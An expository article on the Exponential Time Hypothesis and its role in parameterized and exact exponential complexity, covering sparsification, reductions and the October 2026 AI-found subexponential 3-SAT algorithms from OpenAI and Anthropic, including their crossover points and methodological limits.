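# What the 2026 disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did to parameterized complexity and exact exponential algorithms

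## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the lower bounds built on it

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the assumption that every algorithm for the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and it became the standard tool for arguing that an algorithm for some other hard problem is close to the fastest possible. Researchers relied on it most in the study of exact exponential algorithms, which solve hard problems without approximation while keeping the exponential running time low, and in parameterized complexity, which tries to confine the exponential growth to a parameter, some small number measured on the input. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved ETH by finding 3-SAT algorithms that are slightly faster than exponential.

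### 3-SAT and what P ≠ NP leaves open

An instance of 3-SAT is a formula such as (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ w), where ∨ means OR, ∧ means AND and ¬ means NOT. A literal is a variable or its negation, and each bracket is a clause of at most three literals. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. In k-SAT, a clause may have up to k literals. Here n is the number of variables and m is the number of clauses.

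The running time of an algorithm is the number of steps it needs on the worst formula with n variables. Trying every assignment takes 2^n rounds. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, review the classic faster methods. Monien and Speckenmeyer's method from 1985 takes a shortest clause, say (a ∨ b ∨ c), and splits into three cases: a is true; a is false and b is true; a and b are false and c is true. The cases leave n−1, n−2 and n−3 variables, which gives about 1.84^n steps. Schöning's method from 1999 starts from a random assignment, repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its variables at random, and restarts after 3n flips. It needs about (4/3)^n rounds. Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lists later results of 1.3303^n for a deterministic algorithm and 1.308^n for a randomized one, which also lower the base but leave the exponent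 proportional to n.

The assumption P ≠ NP does not settle whether the exponent in the running time for 3-SAT can shrink from n to, for instance, √n. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, P ≠ NP implies that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it, but 2^n and 2^(√n) both grow faster than every polynomial. The difference between them matters in practice, since with 400 variables 2^(√n) is about a million and 2^n has 121 digits. *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the field's standard survey, by Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, points out that P ≠ NP is compatible even with a 3-SAT algorithm running in time n^(O(log n)), which is barely more than polynomial. Excluding such algorithms requires a stronger assumption.

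### ETH and SETH

*On the Complexity of k-SAT* (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 2001), the journal version of their 1999 paper, defines sₖ for each k as the infimum of all δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time O(2^(δn)). ETH is the assumption that s₃ is greater than 0. Schöning's (4/3)^n bound is roughly 2^(0.415n), so s₃ is at most 0.415 if randomized algorithms are allowed.

*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) states ETH for deterministic algorithms as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) times a polynomial in the length of the formula. Because the same c applies to all algorithms, refuting ETH requires showing that for every c > 0 some algorithm solves 3-SAT within that bound. A single algorithm with running time 2^(o(n)), called subexponential, is enough for every c. Here o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly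 than any constant fraction of n, as √n and n/log n do.

The numbers sₖ never decrease as k grows, because every k-SAT formula is also a (k+1)-SAT formula. Known algorithms for k-SAT take time 2^(n − n/O(k)), so their advantage over trying all assignments shrinks toward zero as clauses get wider. In the open problems at the end of their paper, Impagliazzo and Paturi called it reasonable to believe that the sₖ approach 1. This became the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which states that for every ε > 0 there is a clause width k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

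SETH concerns formulas whose clauses have bounded width, though the bound may be large. A related assumption, CNF-SETH, is that no algorithm can decide the satisfiability of formulas with clauses of any width in time (2−ε)^n times a polynomial in the formula size. Cygan, Dell and colleagues (2012) noted that SETH implies CNF-SETH and that nobody knew whether the converse holds. The difference matters more now because the October 2026 algorithms refute SETH but leave CNF-SETH open.

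### From 3-SAT to Vertex Cover

An assumption about 3-SAT is useful only if it has consequences for other problems. Those consequences come from reductions, which are procedures that turn any 3-SAT formula into an instance of another problem with the same yes-or-no answer. A good first example is Vertex Cover, the problem of deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of a given size. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge.

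The lecture notes for MIT's *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2024) describe the textbook reduction in terms of independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edge between them. Each of the formula's m clauses becomes a triangle whose corners are the clause's three literals, and an edge joins every pair of corners that contradict each other, such as x in one triangle and ¬x in another. If some assignment satisfies the formula, picking one true literal from each clause gives an independent set of size m, because no two of the chosen corners share a triangle or contradict each other. Conversely, an independent set of size m must contain exactly one corner from each triangle, and making those literals true satisfies every clause.

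The vertices outside an independent set form a vertex cover, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when the graph, which has 3m vertices, has a vertex cover of size 2m. In the six-vertex graph for the two-clause formula above, the corners z and w are independent, so the other four (x, ¬y, ¬x and y) touch every edge.

An algorithm for Vertex Cover that runs in time 2^(o(N)) on graphs with N vertices would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(m)), since N = 3m. But ETH is stated in terms of the number of variables n, and a formula can have far more clauses than variables. The number of possible clauses on three distinct variables grows like n^3, and with 100 variables it is already about 1.3 million. On the densest formulas, even a Vertex Cover algorithm with running time 2^(√N) would take about 2^(n^1.5) steps, which is slower than trying all 2^n assignments. The reduction alone therefore excludes only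 running times of 2^(o(N^(1/3))), which is much weaker than excluding 2^(o(N)).

### Sparsification

*Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?* (Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane, 2001) closed this gap with the sparsification lemma, first presented in 1998. For every ε > 0 and every k, there is a constant C such that every k-SAT formula with n variables is equivalent to the OR of at most 2^(εn) k-SAT formulas, each with at most Cn clauses. Producing these formulas takes time 2^(εn) times a polynomial.

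The procedure repeatedly looks for a large group of equally long clauses that share one or more literals, and branches on whether any of the shared literals is true. For example, the clauses (x ∨ y ∨ z) and (x ∨ u ∨ v) share x. If x is true, both clauses disappear, and if x is false, they shrink to (y ∨ z) and (u ∨ v). When no large group is left, no literal occurs very often, so the formula has only linearly many clauses.

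The hard part of the proof is showing that the list stays short. Every time the algorithm takes the "shared part is false" branch, it creates many shorter clauses at once. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that the number of clauses created along any one path of the branching is at most linear in n, so a path can contain only a small number of such steps. Requiring larger groups makes these steps an arbitrarily small share of the path. Since the positions of these rare steps determine the path, there are at most 2^(εn) paths.

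Nobody expects a polynomial-time method for replacing the long list with a single sparse formula. The MIT notes explain that such a method would imply that coNP is contained in NP/poly, a collapse of complexity classes that most theorists think does not happen. ETH-based arguments still work with an exponentially long list because ε can be any positive number, however small.

With the lemma in hand, the lower bound for Vertex Cover follows. A 2^(o(N)) algorithm runs in time 2^(δN), up to a constant factor, for every δ > 0. Ignoring polynomial factors, the argument goes like this:

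1. Fix any c > 0. The goal is to solve 3-SAT in time 2^(cn).
2. Sparsify the formula with ε = c/2. This gives at most 2^(cn/2) formulas, each with at most Cn clauses, where C depends only on c.
3. Turn each of them into a graph by the triangle construction. Each graph has N ≤ 3Cn vertices.
4. Run the Vertex Cover algorithm on each graph, using the bound with δ = c/(6C). One run takes at most 2^(cn/2) steps.
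5. Multiply the number of graphs by the time for each: 2^(cn/2) · 2^(cn/2) = 2^(cn).

Since c was arbitrary, ETH would be false. Hence, if ETH holds, Vertex Cover has no 2^(o(N)) algorithm.

Sparsification also explains why SETH implies ETH, even though ETH is about clauses of width 3 and SETH is about very wide ones. One can split a wide clause into narrow ones by adding new variables. For example, (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ p) ∧ (¬p ∨ c ∨ q) ∧ (¬q ∨ d ∨ e). Splitting a clause of width k adds k−3 variables. This would add far too many variables to a formula with n^k clauses, so one sparsifies first and then splits, which gives 3-SAT formulas on at most kCn variables.

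If ETH is false, 3-SAT has an algorithm with running time 2^(δn) for every δ > 0. For any k, we can then solve k-SAT by sparsifying with ε = 0.4, splitting the clauses and solving each resulting formula with δ = 0.4/(kC). The total time is 2^(0.4n) · 2^(0.4n) = 2^(0.8n). This works for every k, whereas SETH requires some k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(0.8n). The disproof of ETH therefore disproved SETH as well.

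### Reductions that enlarge the input

The triangle construction produces a graph at most a constant factor larger than the formula. Many reductions increase the size by more. Demaine (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, told students that one has to keep track of this growth, called the blowup, when using ETH, although proofs of NP-hardness normally ignore it. Those proofs allow any polynomial growth, but in an ETH bound the growth determines the exponent.

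A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every vertex once, and a planar graph is one that can be drawn without crossing edges. The known reduction from 3-SAT to finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a planar graph produces O(m²) vertices. After sparsification m is at most Cn, so the graph has N ≤ Dn² vertices for some constant D. An algorithm that runs in time 2^(δ√N) on the graph then solves the sparse formula in time 2^(δ√D·n). As with Vertex Cover, if δ can be arbitrarily small, so can the coefficient of n, and ETH fails. Under ETH, therefore, the planar problem has no 2^(o(√N)) algorithm.

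This bound is weaker than 2^(o(N)), but Lokshtanov and colleagues note that an algorithm with running time 2^(O(√N)) exists, so the bound can be improved only by a constant factor in the exponent. In general, if a reduction turns a formula of size n + m into an instance of size N = O((n+m)^b), ETH excludes time 2^(o(N^(1/b))). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists a cubic case among the old bounds. For Terrain Guarding, the problem of placing guards along a jagged line so that they see all of it, ETH excluded only time 2^(o(N^(1/3))).

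### Parameters and treewidth

So far, running time has depended only on the input size n. A parameter k is a second number measured on the input, such as the size of the solution sought. Molter's introductory example is a simple algorithm for Vertex Cover with a budget of k vertices. One end of every edge must be in the cover, so the algorithm repeatedly picks an uncovered edge and tries both ends, stopping after k choices. This takes at most 2^k rounds, each taking time polynomial in the size of the graph. With a million vertices and k = 20, that is about a million rounds. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where f is any computable function and c is a constant. The class of these problems is called FPT. Finding a clique, a set of k vertices all joined to each other, seems to be harder. Checking every set of k vertices takes time n^(O(k)),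 and for the same million vertices and k = 20 there are more than 10^100 sets.

ETH lower bounds carry over to parameters, sometimes easily. A vertex cover never needs more vertices than the graph has, so k ≤ N, and an algorithm that finds one in time 2^(o(k)) times a polynomial would also run in time 2^(o(N)). Liming Cai and David Juedes concluded in 2003 that ETH rules out such an algorithm. Under ETH, the simple branching algorithm is therefore optimal up to the constant in the exponent.

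Treewidth is a different kind of parameter because it measures the shape of a graph, not anything about the solution. A tree decomposition arranges sets of vertices, called bags, in a tree. Every vertex must appear in some bag, the two ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given vertex must be connected within the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth t of a graph is the smallest width possible. A tree has treewidth 1. A cycle through a, b, c and d has treewidth 2, with the bags {a, b, c} and {a, c, d}. A graph whose N vertices are all joined to each other has treewidth N−1. Pathwidth is the same measure with the bags arranged in a path.

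Many hard problems can be solved efficiently on graphs of small treewidth by dynamic programming, which solves a problem piece by piece and stores the partial answers. To find a largest independent set, the algorithm works from the leaves of the tree towards the root. For each subset of a bag, it records the size of the largest independent set that lies in the part of the graph already processed and meets the bag in exactly that subset. A bag has at most t+1 vertices, so its table has at most 2^(t+1) entries, and the total time is 2^t times a polynomial.

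### What rested on ETH by September 2026

The results fall into four families, and the table gives one sample bound from each. Lokshtanov and colleagues cover the first three. Pasin Manurangsi proved the last bound in 2017, and Brunner and colleagues report it.

| Family | Sample problem | What the assumption excluded | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithms | Coloring a graph on n vertices with three colors | Time 2^(o(n)) | ETH |
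| Dynamic programming on tree decompositions | Independent Set on graphs of treewidth t | Time (2−ε)^t · n^(O(1)) for any ε > 0 | SETH |
| The W-hierarchy, a ladder of classes above FPT | Finding a clique of k vertices among n | Time f(k) · n^(o(k)) for any computable f | ETH |
| Approximation | Densest k-Subgraph: choosing k of n vertices with as many edges among them as possible | Coming within a factor n^(1/(log log n)^c) of the best choice in polynomial time, for some constant c > 0 | ETH |

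The table shows that the two hypotheses serve different purposes. ETH cannot separate 2^t from 1.9^t, because both have an exponent proportional to t. Much of the work on exact algorithms aims to lower such bases, and researchers needed SETH to prove bounds that precise.

After 1999 the bounds accumulated steadily. Jianer Chen and colleagues used ETH to prove the bound on cliques in the mid-2000s. In 2010 Mihai Pătraşcu and Ryan Williams showed that under SETH no algorithm can find a dominating set of k vertices (one that contains or neighbors every vertex) in time O(n^(k−ε)). Brunner and colleagues estimate that "hundreds if not thousands" of lower bounds based on ETH had been published by 2026. That year Erik Demaine, William Gasarch and Mohammad Hajiaghayi published a textbook on lower bounds, *Computational Intractability*. Lance Fortnow, who shares the blog Computational Complexity with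 Gasarch, called the book "badly timed" in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post from the week of the disproof.

The main evidence for ETH was that decades of work on 3-SAT had produced only algorithms of the form c^n. Impagliazzo and colleagues had also proved that an algorithm subexponential in the number of variables or vertices for any one of k-SAT, k-Colorability for k ≥ 3, Independent Set, Vertex Cover and Clique would give such algorithms for all of them. Many people had tried to speed up each of these problems, and nobody had found a subexponential algorithm for any of them.

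SETH always had more doubters than ETH. Pătraşcu and Williams did not believe it, and presented their theorem on dominating sets as a possible route to faster satisfiability algorithms. In the 2024 lecture notes, Williams gave Super-SETH, a still stronger version, at most a 10% chance of being true. Lokshtanov and colleagues warned in their survey that even ETH had nothing like the consensus behind P ≠ NP.

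### When the assumption of a theorem fails

Each theorem of the form "if ETH holds, then this problem has no algorithm with this running time" is still true, because an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. Before October 2026, a researcher who accepted ETH could use such a theorem to conclude that Vertex Cover has no subexponential algorithm. Now that ETH has been disproved, one can't infer from the theorem whether such an algorithm exists.

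The consequences of ETH and SETH can be true even though the hypotheses are false, as Fortnow warned in his post, so the disproof does not show that the excluded algorithms exist. A reduction from 3-SAT to another problem translates formulas into instances of that problem, so a fast algorithm for the problem yields one for 3-SAT. But solving that problem with a fast 3-SAT algorithm requires a translation in the opposite direction that does not use too many variables.

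Vertex Cover has such a translation into 3-SAT, which is half of the equivalence that Impagliazzo and colleagues proved. It therefore now has a subexponential algorithm, and its old lower bound is false. For Subset Sum (deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target) and the Traveling Salesman problem, Fortnow notes that the known translations into 3-SAT need too many variables, so the best running times remain roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n. The search for a clique of k vertices is in a similar position. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, observes that the reductions behind the clique lower bound "go only one way", and that the new algorithms are not known to give time f(k) · n^(o(k)). The clique lower bound may well be true, although it has lost its support.

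Lokshtanov and colleagues had argued that these theorems are useful even to people who doubt ETH. Any algorithm that beats such a bound, they said, also gives a better algorithm for satisfiability, so one should work on satisfiability directly and not expect much from tricks specific to the original problem. Part of that argument still holds, because the reductions never depended on ETH. A Vertex Cover algorithm with running time 2^(N^0.9) would still give a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent is n raised to a fixed power below 1, and the October 2026 algorithms are nowhere near that fast. Brunner and colleagues therefore keep the reductions but replace ETH with the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990.

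## The October 2026 algorithms and how much faster they are

OpenAI and Anthropic arrived at nearly the same theorem within days of each other. For every fixed k, a deterministic algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), times a polynomial in the length of the formula. The algorithm also decides satisfiability, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero. Since log log n grows much more slowly than √log n, the factor multiplying n in the exponent tends to zero, and the algorithm runs in subexponential time.

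OpenAI posted its preprint, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, on 17 October and revised it on 25 October. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, report that the algorithm needs only polynomial space. They also report that the theorem gives a better bound of 2^(O(n/√log n)), without the log log n, when the number of clauses is at most a constant times n. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed on 27 October. According to its provenance statement, an internal Claude research model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

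### Counting by interpolation

OpenAI's preprint contains two algorithms. The one in the main text is slightly slower, with an exponent of n(log log n)²/√log n, but easier to follow. Dias and Lima explain it with a small example.

Each clause gets a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of all the scores is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so adding up the products over all 2^n assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50, with no clause containing variables from both, one could count the satisfying assignments of each group separately and multiply the two counts, which takes 2 · 2^50 rounds instead of 2^100. Hard formulas cannot be split this way, because many clauses connect different groups however one divides the variables.

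OpenAI's algorithm gets around this by changing the formula gradually. Take (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), which has five satisfying assignments. The two clauses share x₂, so the formula does not split. In the second clause, replace x₂ by the mixture (1−T)·x₂ + T·x₃, where T is a number that one can choose:

- At T = 0 the formula is the original one.
- At T = 1 the second clause has become (x₃ ∨ x₃) and no longer involves x₂. The formula splits. The first clause has three satisfying assignments on x₁ and x₂, the second has one on x₃, and the sum of products is 3 · 1 = 3.
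- At other values of T the scores can be fractions, and the sum does not count anything. But it is always a polynomial in T, in this case 5 − 2T.

One point and the slope determine a straight line. At T = 1 the value is 3 and the slope is −2, so the value at T = 0 is 5, which is the count.

For a large formula, the polynomial has a higher degree. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value and several derivatives at several points where the formula almost splits, then uses them to reconstruct the value at T = 0. The formula never splits completely because no choice of T cuts every link. Some clauses still depend on other groups through summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group, so the algorithm has to try every combination of values that the summaries can take.

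The running time therefore comes from trying all assignments within one group, going through the summaries, and computing the derivatives. Smaller groups require more summaries, and using fewer summaries or fewer points requires more derivatives. OpenAI's construction balances the three with about √log n/(log log n)² groups. Trying all assignments within one group then takes 2^(O(n(log log n)²/√log n)) steps, and the other two parts take no longer. The number of groups grows extremely slowly. With constants ignored and natural logarithms, the formula for it gives about 0.6 at n = 2^1000 and does not reach 2 until n is around 2^83,000.

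### Counting by merging a network

The sharper bound comes from a different technique, which combines tables of numbers along a network. OpenAI uses a version of it in Appendix D of the preprint, and Anthropic's whole algorithm rests on it. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, sets out Anthropic's version in detail. It works roughly like this:

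1. **Build a network.** Divide the clauses into groups, and give every occurrence of a variable its own copy. The copies of one variable have to agree, so link them in a chain of equality tests. Each group becomes a node, and each test between two groups becomes a bit that the two nodes share. A node also has a table, with one number for every combination of its shared bits. Multiplying the table entries and adding up the products over all values of the shared bits gives the number of satisfying assignments.
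2. **Arrange the nodes in a square grid** of g rows and g columns. Merging each row into a single node leaves g nodes, and so does merging each column. A merge eliminates the bits that the merged nodes shared with each other. But two nodes in different rows and different columns keep their shared bits whichever way one merges.
3. **Rewrite the bits on the diagonals.** Any two rows and two columns meet in four nodes, the corners of a rectangle. Suppose that each diagonal of the rectangle carries three bits. Merging the rows leaves six bits to handle, and merging the columns also leaves six. Anthropic's identity, which comes from the multiplication table of an eight-dimensional number system called the octonions, replaces the equality tests on the diagonals by a sum R + C, divided by two. With R, merging rows leaves only three bits and merging columns leaves six. With C, merging columns leaves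 three and merging rows leaves six.
4. **Merge in the cheaper direction.** Multiplying out the sums for all rectangles gives a long list of terms, each with either R or C for every rectangle. In each term, a rectangle contributes nine bits to the two directions together, where it used to contribute twelve. So in at least one direction no more than three quarters of the diagonal bits are left, and the algorithm merges in that direction.
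5. **Repeat** with the merged network, which is a smaller instance of the same problem.

Some of the terms have minus signs, and only the complete sum is meaningful, so the algorithm has to count satisfying assignments and cannot stop at the first one.

Anthropic's paper also has a more elaborate identity for long strings of bits, which improves the factor from 3/4 to about 1/√2. That factor explains the square root in the running time. Suppose a network with S shared bits takes time 2^(eS), where e = 1 for brute force. If one level of the recursion can handle K nodes, the next can handle roughly K², and it multiplies e by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so after ℓ levels log K has grown by a factor of 2^ℓ while e has shrunk by a factor of 2^(ℓ/2). This makes e proportional to 1/√log K. The proof sets K to m^(1/9), where m is the number of clauses, so log K is proportional to log m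 and e is proportional to 1/√log m.

Formulas with many clauses must first be sparsified so that each variable occurs in at most Δ clauses. The network for a sparsified formula has on the order of n log Δ shared bits. But the number of sparsified formulas must be smaller than 2^(εn) for every fixed ε, so Δ must grow with n. Majdoddin attributes the log log n factor in the general bound to log Δ.

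### Machine-checked and simplified proofs

Anthropic reports that it formalized its result in Lean 4, and OpenAI released a Lean proof alongside its preprint. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the intended one. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the result, with a weaker bound that is still subexponential. Lance Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity calls this bound "slightly weaker" than the one in the paper, but either bound is enough to refute ETH.

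People took longer to understand the proof than to verify it. When Anthropic put its paper online, the listing gave the level of human understanding as "some parts". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote their own proofs, which aim for simplicity rather than the best bound, Computational Complexity reported on 28 October. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. It also mentions an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux about nondeterministic Turing machines, idealized computers that are allowed to guess. A deterministic machine can simulate T steps of such a machine in time 2^(O(T(log log T)³/√log T)), which is subexponential in T.

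A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that it has 18 pages, while Dias and Lima put OpenAI's proof at 60. Mazor and Pass write that the main ideas are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, try out constructions and formalize proof sketches.

### The size of the saving

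Before October, the best algorithm was randomized and took about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n). *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* traces this record to a 1998 method called PPSZ, after its four inventors. PPSZ goes through the variables in random order and gives each one the value that a simple inference forces, or a random value if none is forced. Between 2005 and October 2026, every improvement to the record was in the fourth decimal place of the base or beyond. The last of these, by Jiang and Cai in July 2026, was in the eighth decimal place.

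PPSZ's exponent is 0.386 per variable at every input size, but the exponent per variable in the new bounds shrinks as n grows. The table shows this using natural logarithms, as OpenAI's preprint does, and with the hidden constants set to 1.

| Number of variables n | Any formula: log log n/√log n | At most a constant number of clauses per variable: 1/√log n | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.706 | 0.269 | 0.386 |
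| 2^100 | 0.509 | 0.120 | 0.386 |
| 2^1000 | 0.248 | 0.038 | 0.386 |

For a million variables, the general bound would be about 2^706,000 steps, compared with 2^386,000 for the older algorithm. It would become lower than the older algorithm's only at about n = 2^261, or roughly 10^79 variables. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. With base-2 logarithms, the values in the first column would be larger (0.97, 0.66 and 0.32), but still only the last would be below the record.

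The column for formulas with few clauses looks much better, and with a constant of 1 the new algorithm would already be faster at a million variables. Dias and Lima, however, traced the constants through OpenAI's Appendix D and got about 600,000 for random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, the density at which such formulas typically switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable.

Even small constants have a large effect because the exponent shrinks so slowly. Halving 1/√log n means quadrupling log n, which means raising n to the fourth power. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables there must be before the general bound beats even the 2^n steps of trying every assignment: about 10^32 with a constant of 2, 10^126 with a constant of 3, and 10^3517 with a constant of 10.

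### Crossover points

The crossover point is the input size above which the new algorithm has a better proven running time than the old one. According to Anthropic's paper, its bound for formulas with m clauses beats trying all assignments only if m is above 2^8000. The older algorithms are much faster than trying all assignments, so the crossover point against them is even higher. Majdoddin computed it for counting the satisfying assignments of 3-SAT formulas, then lowered it by changing parts of the algorithm and proving that each change works. The table gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of clauses at the crossover, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

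| Version of Anthropic's algorithm | One clause per variable | 4.26 clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 33,858 | 552,042 |
| Smallest group sizes that the proof permits | 28,761 | 246,356 |
| Recursion starts from smaller networks | 22,264 | 197,966 |
| Fast matrix multiplication instead of brute force on the smallest networks | 5,396 | 51,204 |
| Exact count of the shared bits | 1,538 | 47,986 |
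| Better grouping of the clauses | 417 | 10,766 |

The last change helps because the recursion gains more on larger networks. In the published version, a formula with m clauses fills a network of m^(1/9) nodes. With the better grouping and one clause per variable, it can fill a network of about m^0.41 nodes. All of these numbers are optimistic because they include only the largest term in the running time.

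For 3-SAT formulas with any number of clauses, Majdoddin estimates that similar changes lower the crossover from 2^(2.2 · 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 · 10^9). These crossovers are much larger than those for formulas with one clause per variable because the network for general formulas has about 2,500 shared bits per variable, counted from both ends, instead of about 4. The overhead per shared bit must therefore fall to a few ten-thousandths before the algorithm gains anything, and it falls only as 1/√log K.

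OpenAI's algorithms need even larger inputs. For the one in Appendix D, Majdoddin estimates a crossover at 2^(4.4 · 10^10) clauses, assuming one clause per variable. Dias and Lima found that on formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the same algorithm's guaranteed running time stays above 2^n, the number of possible assignments, until the number of variables and clauses together exceeds 2^(10^9). Szeider found that the main-text algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The Appendix D algorithm is one on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Both algorithms therefore try every assignment on any formula that fits into a computer's memory.

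### Limits of the method

Majdoddin proves that no algorithm of the kind described above can bring the crossover down to formulas that people want to solve, however good its constants are. Any algorithm that arranges nodes in a grid, rewrites the diagonals and merges rows or columns has a cost per shared bit of at least 1/log₂ K. Anthropic's recursion achieves about 1/√log K, so there is room for improvement. But in Majdoddin's model, which again considers only the largest term, even a perfect grid algorithm would gain nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

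A practical algorithm would need a cost per bit that falls as a fixed power of K, such as 1/K^0.1. The crossover would then grow only polynomially, instead of exponentially, as the required cost per bit gets smaller. Majdoddin argues that this would take identities connecting three or more merged groups at once. Nobody has found a construction that uses such identities, and Majdoddin expects they would not be enough on their own.

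The same paper also gives a lower bound of 1/(log₂ K)³ on the cost per bit of algorithms that use two balanced and homogeneous merges. This bound is weaker, but it still rules out a running time of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0, because n/(log n)³ eventually exceeds n^(1−ε). Algorithms of this type therefore cannot refute SH. OpenAI's algorithm in Appendix D is outside the class that Majdoddin studied.

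Dias and Lima prove a different kind of limit for OpenAI's interpolation method. They consider its simplest form, which scores each clause directly, as in the example above. To cut a link, some coefficient, such as the 1−T in front of x₂, must go from 1 at T = 0 to 0 at the point where the algorithm evaluates the polynomial. A low-degree polynomial can be zero at only a few points, so there is always some point where the algorithm can cut only a few links, and evaluation there remains slow if the formula is tangled. On random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, the method takes at least 2^(c√n) time for some constant c > 0.

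That bound is far below the running time OpenAI proved, and Dias and Lima do not determine where the true running time lies between the two. So unlike Majdoddin's result, theirs does not exclude a running time of, say, 2^(n^0.9) for this form of the method. It also does not apply to OpenAI's two faster algorithms, which replace the clauses by parity checks or use networks. Both sets of limits apply only to particular methods, so a different kind of algorithm for 3-SAT could still be much faster.

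### Faster than every 2^(cn), slower than every 2^(n^(1−ε))

As Molter observes, the new algorithms do not save a fixed power of the input size. Apart from constants, the new exponent is n divided by (√log n)/(log log n). At n = 2^1000 this divisor is only about 4, while getting an exponent of n^0.99 would mean dividing n by n^0.01, which is 1,024. The gap keeps growing with n, because every fixed power of n eventually outgrows every power of log n.

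The saving is so small that even a translation into 3-SAT with on the order of n log n variables does not give a subexponential algorithm, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out. Substituting n log n for n in the running time makes the exponent roughly n · √log n · log log n, which is more than n. Subexponential algorithms for all problems in NP would require a far larger saving. According to Computational Complexity, 3-SAT would have to be solvable in time 2^(n^(o(1))), where the power of n in the exponent shrinks to zero.

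For large n, the exponent in the new running time is smaller than cn for every constant c > 0, so ETH is false. But the exponent is larger than n^(1−ε) for every constant ε > 0, so SH remains open.

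## Exact algorithms: which problems became faster and which did not

Before October 2026, ETH ruled out algorithms with running time 2^(o(n)) for a long list of problems on graphs with n vertices. Many of these problems now have such algorithms, so their old lower bounds are false, not merely unsupported. Whether a problem can now be solved faster depends mainly on how many variables it takes to write it as a 3-SAT formula. A number proportional to n is small enough, but n log n is too many.

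### Translations with linearly many variables

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane published the sparsification lemma together with a definition of reductions that preserve subexponential running times. A subexponential reduction family (SERF) from problem A to problem B consists of one reduction for each ε > 0. On an input of size n, this reduction may take 2^(εn) steps, ignoring polynomial factors, and may produce up to that many instances of B. Each instance must have size at most Cn, where C depends only on ε. By the same calculation as for Vertex Cover, a subexponential algorithm for B gives one for A.

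The ETH lower bound for Vertex Cover used a SERF from 3-SAT to Vertex Cover. An algorithm for Vertex Cover requires one from Vertex Cover to 3-SAT, and Impagliazzo and colleagues had found SERFs to 3-SAT for a whole class of problems called SNP. Roughly, a problem is in SNP if its solutions are markings of the input that one can check by applying a fixed test to every group of t elements, for some constant t. In graph 3-coloring, for example, the marking gives each vertex one of three colors, and the test fails if two adjacent vertices have the same color. Size-constrained SNP also allows a condition on the number of marked elements, as in Independent Set, where no two marked vertices may be adjacent and at least k vertices must be marked.

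Problems such as Independent Set are easy to write as formulas. For a graph with 1,000 vertices, the formula has 1,000 variables, where x_v means that vertex v is in the set, and a clause (¬x_u ∨ ¬x_v) for every edge uv. It can have up to 499,500 clauses, but the exponent in the new general bound depends only on the number of variables.

The condition "at least k marks" requires a circuit that counts the marks, with one extra variable per gate. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (Chen, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) shows that a tree of adders is small enough. The tree adds the n bits in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Level j has about n/2^j additions of numbers with roughly j bits. The number of gates is therefore proportional to n · (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2n, so the whole formula has O(n) variables.

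Independent Set can be solved in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). So can Vertex Cover, because the vertices outside an independent set form a vertex cover, and Clique, because swapping edges and non-edges turns a clique into an independent set. The ETH-based lower bounds that ruled out 2^(o(n))-time algorithms for these three problems and for three-coloring are all false.

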